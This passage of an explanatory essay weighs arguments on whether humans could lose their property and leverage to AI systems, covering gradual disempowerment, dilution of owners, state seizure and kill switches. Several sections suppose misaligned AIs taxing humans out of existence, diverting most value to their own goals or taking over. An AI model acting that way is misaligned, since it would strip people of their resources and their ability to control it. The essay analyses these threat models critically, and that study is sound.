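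So by Assadi's own account, the weaker side can lose nine-tenths of its land even when the stronger side behaves rationally. That is consistent with his main claim that AIs with property rights probably wouldn't kill us and take everything. He puts the chance of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if AIs get those rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He also accepts that his proposal would fail against a single AI that quickly outgrew all the others and could do everything it needed by itself, because that AI wouldn't need anyone's trust.

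### Losing property without a theft

AIs could also take human property without breaking any law. J Bostock, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thought AIs that didn't care about humans would vote for taxes that people couldn't afford. He asked how he would pay his land tax if his flat could hold several hundred server racks, and suggested that an economy of AIs might even tax atoms, including the carbon in his body.

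Another commenter, Roko, replied that people could benefit from growth without producing anything by buying index funds or scarce commodities such as gold, and that these investments should rise faster than their tax bills. Taxes on land might rise faster still, though, if land values soar, as Trammell and Patel think they might. Suppose a woman has $1 million in a fund that returns 10% a year, and the tax on her flat starts at $10,000 and rises by 20% a year. The tax would exceed the fund's annual return within 27 years, and sooner if she paid it out of the fund. She could sell the flat and move somewhere cheaper, but a tax on atoms would apply wherever she lived.

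Roko also gave a more general answer, similar to Assadi's. A group that taxed humans out of existence would be showing others how to do the same to it. He thinks secure property is stable when nobody knows who will be powerful next and when agents either dislike risk or gain from investing, trading and specialising. Bostock replied that this argument depends on many unstated assumptions, such as how cautious AIs are and how much they specialise, and that people could still lose everything if any of them were wrong.

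Precedent is probably weaker protection against taxes than against theft, because governments routinely tax people and nobody takes this as a sign that property rights are ending. Salib and Goldstein point out that few governments tax foreign companies into ruin, even though those companies can't vote, but they attribute this to what a country gains from doing business with them. Idle humans wouldn't have that protection. Obsolete AIs might resist a high tax on land, since they would have to pay it too, but they could move to smaller computers that need less land, while people would still need land for housing and food.

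## How owners could lose their leverage without a takeover

People could lose control of their wealth even if AIs do as they are told and nobody breaks the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies and governments have served people partly because they needed them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. That need gives people leverage. If machines can do the work and the fighting, people lose that leverage even if nobody sets out to take it from them.

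### What being needed is worth

American workers earn about 60% of the country's GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Companies therefore have to pay people to get things made, and they mostly have to make things people want. Once AI can do the work more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff out of loyalty will have higher costs than its rivals and lose business. As wages disappear, companies will have less reason to make what ordinary people want and more reason to serve whoever still has money.

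An investor is safer than a worker at this stage because she still has dividends to spend. But she relies on the state to enforce her property rights, and the state's incentives would change too. A government that lives off taxes on people's work gains by keeping them healthy, educated and reasonably content. It also needs soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. David Duvenaud, a co-author of Kulveit's, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives off taxes on AI to a rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil and has less need to bargain with its citizens.

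Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway has large oil revenues and still treats its citizens well, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and the rest of its economy depends on people's work.

The state could respond by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this would make people more dependent on the state at a time when it needed them less. Companies that profit from automation could also spend some of their profits lobbying against the tax.

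### When a smaller share becomes too little

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, humans stay well off but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs, although the economy is rich. Barnett thinks relative disempowerment could be acceptable. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, he describes a "peaceful human disempowerment" in which humans lose much of their share of wealth, prestige and authority but live alongside AIs without violence. He wouldn't count it as peaceful if AIs heated the atmosphere until people died.

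Relative disempowerment can become absolute when people need something in fixed supply. Suppose people and AIs all spend the same fraction of their wealth on land. If people own 1% of all wealth, they can afford 1% of the land, however rich they are in other ways. That is about 180 square metres per person, counting deserts and ice, which is enough for a house but far too little to grow a person's food by today's methods. People could spend a larger fraction of their wealth on land than AIs do, or eat food made in factories, but the factories would need energy, which AIs would also bid for.

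Duvenaud expects the early years to go well for most people, with cheap goods and excellent services. He worries about a later period, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce again. He imagines a family living in luxury on a single acre, which those running the government or the rest of the economy come to see as criminally decadent because the same energy could run millions of virtual beings who seem to deserve it more. A new law might then take the family's acre, even if no one had outbid them for it.

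He told Wiblin that humans would plausibly collect some small rent forever, and that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why they wouldn't. But he claims they would be in a very vulnerable position.

### How owners get diluted

Even if courts enforce every property title, people who start out owning everything could end up owning very little. The AI researcher Beren Millidge made this argument in 2024, using the industrial revolution as his model. Landowning aristocrats entered it with most of the capital and control of the government, but within 100 to 200 years they were minor players at best.

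Industrialists who started with much less wealth overtook landowners partly because factories and railways could earn far more than farmland. AI may also create new kinds of capital, and owning most of today's assets doesn't guarantee a large share of the new ones.

An owner could try to buy a share of everything, as index funds do with listed companies. But in periods like this most growth comes from new firms, and no fund can buy into all of them. Some of the best never need much outside money. An industrialist who bought his first factory with a small loan could pay for the next ones out of profits, so other investors never got the chance to invest.

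Millidge also thinks owners would struggle to charge newcomers the full value of what they supply. A landlord could take nearly all of a tenant farmer's surplus because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield. He couldn't do that to a factory owner, who knew much better than the landlord what the site was worth to the factory. If AIs can hold property, they could keep some of their gains for the same reason and reinvest them.

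Shareholders usually have less control than their shares should give them, because managers know far more about the business. AI managers would know even more and act faster, so Millidge thinks people could lose practical control of companies while still owning most of the shares.

Even small losses add up. If a fraction l of all wealth passes to newcomers in each round of growth and never comes back, the old owners' share after n rounds is

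(1 − l)ⁿ

| Passing to newcomers each round | Rounds until old owners have half | Rounds until they have 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 458 |
| 10% | 7 | 44 |
| 50% | 1 | 7 |

Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half the value in today's economy, as they did in the industrial revolution. That share would put them near the bottom row.

But the old owners can get richer even as their share falls. If l is 10% and the economy doubles each round, after seven rounds they have 48% of the total and are 61 times as rich as when they started. Their share falls more slowly if the newcomers capture 10% of the growth on the old owners' capital, rather than 10% of everything the old owners have. In that case, l is only 5% when the economy doubles, and the old owners' share takes about 14 rounds to halve.

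The bigger problem is that in the historical cases wealth passed from some people to others, so they can't show how fast it would pass from people to AIs, which can't legally own anything today. If that doesn't change, Millidge's argument implies that anyone who owns the wrong shares would lose out to a new set of human billionaires, not that human ownership would end.

### Could AIs invest for their owners?

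Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar objection to Kulveit and colleagues. If AIs earn no wages, he argues, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. The owners wouldn't have to understand the new economy, because AIs could invest for them, much as venture capitalists do for their clients now. If AIs do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running an AI, because people can quickly make more of them. And if AIs still earned more than that, people could tax their income at over 50% and share out the proceeds.

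Davidson therefore expects wealth to end up with a small fraction of humans rather than with no humans at all. He finds it hard to see how the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would lose out if their AIs were honest and told them what was coming. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

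Kulveit replied in the comments that both parts of this plan would make people more dependent on the state, which has to enforce their titles and collect the tax. Davidson asked why that would be new, since property already depends completely on the state. Duvenaud answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. His answer shows that people would have much more to lose from theft, but not that theft would become more likely.

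Duvenaud also pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good the advice they received. (Anthropic has since filed to list its shares.) Another commenter replied that such rules would restrict AIs at least as much as people, and so would favour the humans allowed to invest. That seems right and supports Davidson's view that wealth would concentrate among humans, but it wouldn't help anyone with an ordinary savings account.

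Kulveit also doubted whether income collected in a person's name would be hers to use. British kings once had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the money. The tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king now has almost no say over the duties or the spending. A company's owners could likewise lose the use of its income without any AI disobeying. Its founder might tell an AI to run the company forever, keep all its intellectual property and reinvest every profit, with no humans involved because he considers them less reliable guardians. If the AI did as he asked, nobody would ever receive a dividend.

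One commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power gradually. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II was overthrown, and later kings gave up most of their remaining power knowing that Louis XVI had been executed in France. The commenter thought this looked more like an AI takeover than gradual disempowerment. This is a good objection to using kings as an example of peaceful decline, but they still show that a title can long outlast the power that came with it.

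Davidson describes a version of the story that he finds coherent. In it, AIs don't seek power but aren't fully aligned either, and anyone who wants to compete has to use them. Each AI diverts more than 99% of the value to its own goals and gives its owner the rest. The owners keep their titles and could see what is happening, but many prefer not to look. Davidson doubts things would go that far, partly because people could set millions of AI researchers to work on the problem.

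### Pensioners and aristocrats

Barnett, commenting on a summary of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that people could live as retirees do today, on savings, investments and public pensions. They would have no labour worth selling, but could trade land or shares for what AIs produce. He doesn't think their weakness would make this unsafe. The rest of the world could easily overpower any one of us today, but most people don't live in fear of that, because the law protects them.

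But today's workers have reasons to protect pensioners, since they expect to grow old themselves and often have retired parents. Neither reason would apply to AIs, so the comparison only works if AIs have another reason to protect human pensioners, such as fear of setting a bad precedent.

Another commenter asked whether humans would have to earn as much on their capital as AIs did, since otherwise AIs would eventually own nearly all capital. Suppose humans start with 99% of all wealth and earn 10% a year, while AIs start with 1% and earn 20%, and everyone reinvests everything. The AIs would own half of all wealth after about 53 years. By then humans would be more than 150 times as rich as they were at the start, so both Barnett and his critic could cite this example in their favor. If Davidson is right that AIs would invest on people's behalf, the two rates of return might be much closer.

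Barnett drew a more optimistic lesson from the aristocracy than Millidge did. He argued that aristocrats lost influence as a class but didn't necessarily become worse off individually, because the whole economy was growing. Duvenaud told Wiblin that, as far as he understood, the English aristocracy "ended up a little bit poorer in absolute terms", even though they had owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs who were getting rich.

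Neither of them gave figures, so the example doesn't show whether owners would end up poorer. Millidge agrees with Barnett about living standards and expects people who invest well to get much richer even as their share shrinks. He also thinks the transition could take decades or centuries, and that people might keep political power on Earth for longer than economic power.

### A state with obedient machines

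The state could also take what owners have. Fernando Borretti (2026), in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, argues that shares in AI companies won't protect anyone, including billionaires. He imagines an economy, in 2036 or earlier, in which AIs do all the work, the state enforces property rights, and a small group of shareholders produces nothing and commands no troops.

The state might leave owners alone in peacetime. But suppose a war breaks out and the state wants their factories. If the owners sue, the state could arrest them and take their shares. The next day, a missile company could have a board of generals and members of Congress, and the AI running the company would keep building missiles.

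The usual reply, which Assadi draws from Soviet Russia, is that a state that robs its people ends up poorer. Borretti says this is true only because creating wealth has so far required people. He says obedient AIs would keep working after the state took what they produced, and compares them to bees, which go straight back to work after someone takes their honey.

This seriously weakens the economic case for property rights, which is mostly about incentives. Borretti concedes that an economy where people still have productive roles might do better than one run entirely by AIs, because of comparative advantage. If so, the state would still have a reason to keep some people willing to work, but it could do that by paying them well, without protecting anyone who lived only off shares.

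Borretti's war example is less convincing, because states at war don't always expropriate owners. The United States took over its railways in December 1917, paid the owners for their use and handed the lines back in 1920. But it still needed private investors afterwards, so Borretti could say this fits his explanation.

The argument also assumes that the AIs would obey whoever had seized the company. If their makers had trained them to follow the law, they might refuse orders from a board that had taken power illegally. The state would first have to change the law, which is easier in some countries than in others.

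A government would also have a reason to wait before seizing existing factories, because doing so would scare off the people it still needed to fund and build new ones. That reason would disappear once AIs could plan, pay for and build everything themselves. Investors who expected this would want their money back before then, and a promise not to seize anything later wouldn't reassure them much if they thought the government would have no reason to keep it.

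Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think such fears may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose work it doesn't consider very valuable, especially the elderly, and Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would end this. If one rich person cheats on his taxes today, the others in effect organise against him, because their taxes fund the courts that make him pay. Each goes along because the others would punish anyone who didn't.

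This is evidence that states can support people they don't need, but not that they would if they needed almost no one. Today's transfers come from countries full of voters who work or used to work, and who have elderly relatives. Trammell and Ho accept that democracy may have spread partly because industry brought workers together in cities and taught them to read, which made it easier for them to strike for political rights.

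Trammell and Ho also describe how owners could regain some leverage. The state could give each citizen valuable machines with a kill switch that lets the owner shut them down or even destroy them. Switching off capital would then work like a strike. Seizure is easy in Borretti's story because the government can count on a seized factory running the next morning, and kill switches would remove that assurance. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea might sound cartoonish and that putting such devices in critical infrastructure could be extremely dangerous. A state with much better AIs than its citizens have might also find a way to disable the switches before it took anything.

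### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment portray people as too passive. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it. They mention revolt only briefly, he says, and assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks the highly skilled workers whom AI displaces may organise better than the machine-breakers did.

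He is right that a smooth slide into powerlessness is only one possibility. But he grants that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and strikes work because employers need the strikers. His examples are therefore better evidence that people will resist while AI is replacing them than that they could win afterward. Duvenaud thinks resistance could even backfire. He expects that if 30% or 40% of people had nothing to do but protest, governments would restrict protest to avoid collapse.

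Successful resistance might not help large owners either. Jedlička imagines a bloc of people who depend on the AI industry facing a movement of people the industry has displaced. If the displaced won, they could keep humans in charge and still confiscate the other side's shares.

He also questions Kulveit and colleagues' description of disempowerment as "global and permanent", because he doubts it would be the same everywhere. The European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, may be better able to absorb mass job losses, and China's government can control how quickly companies adopt AI. If countries did differ, owners who spread their assets across several of them would be less exposed to any one government. But they can't move land or a power station, and the countries that protected owners best would have to keep up with rivals that didn't.
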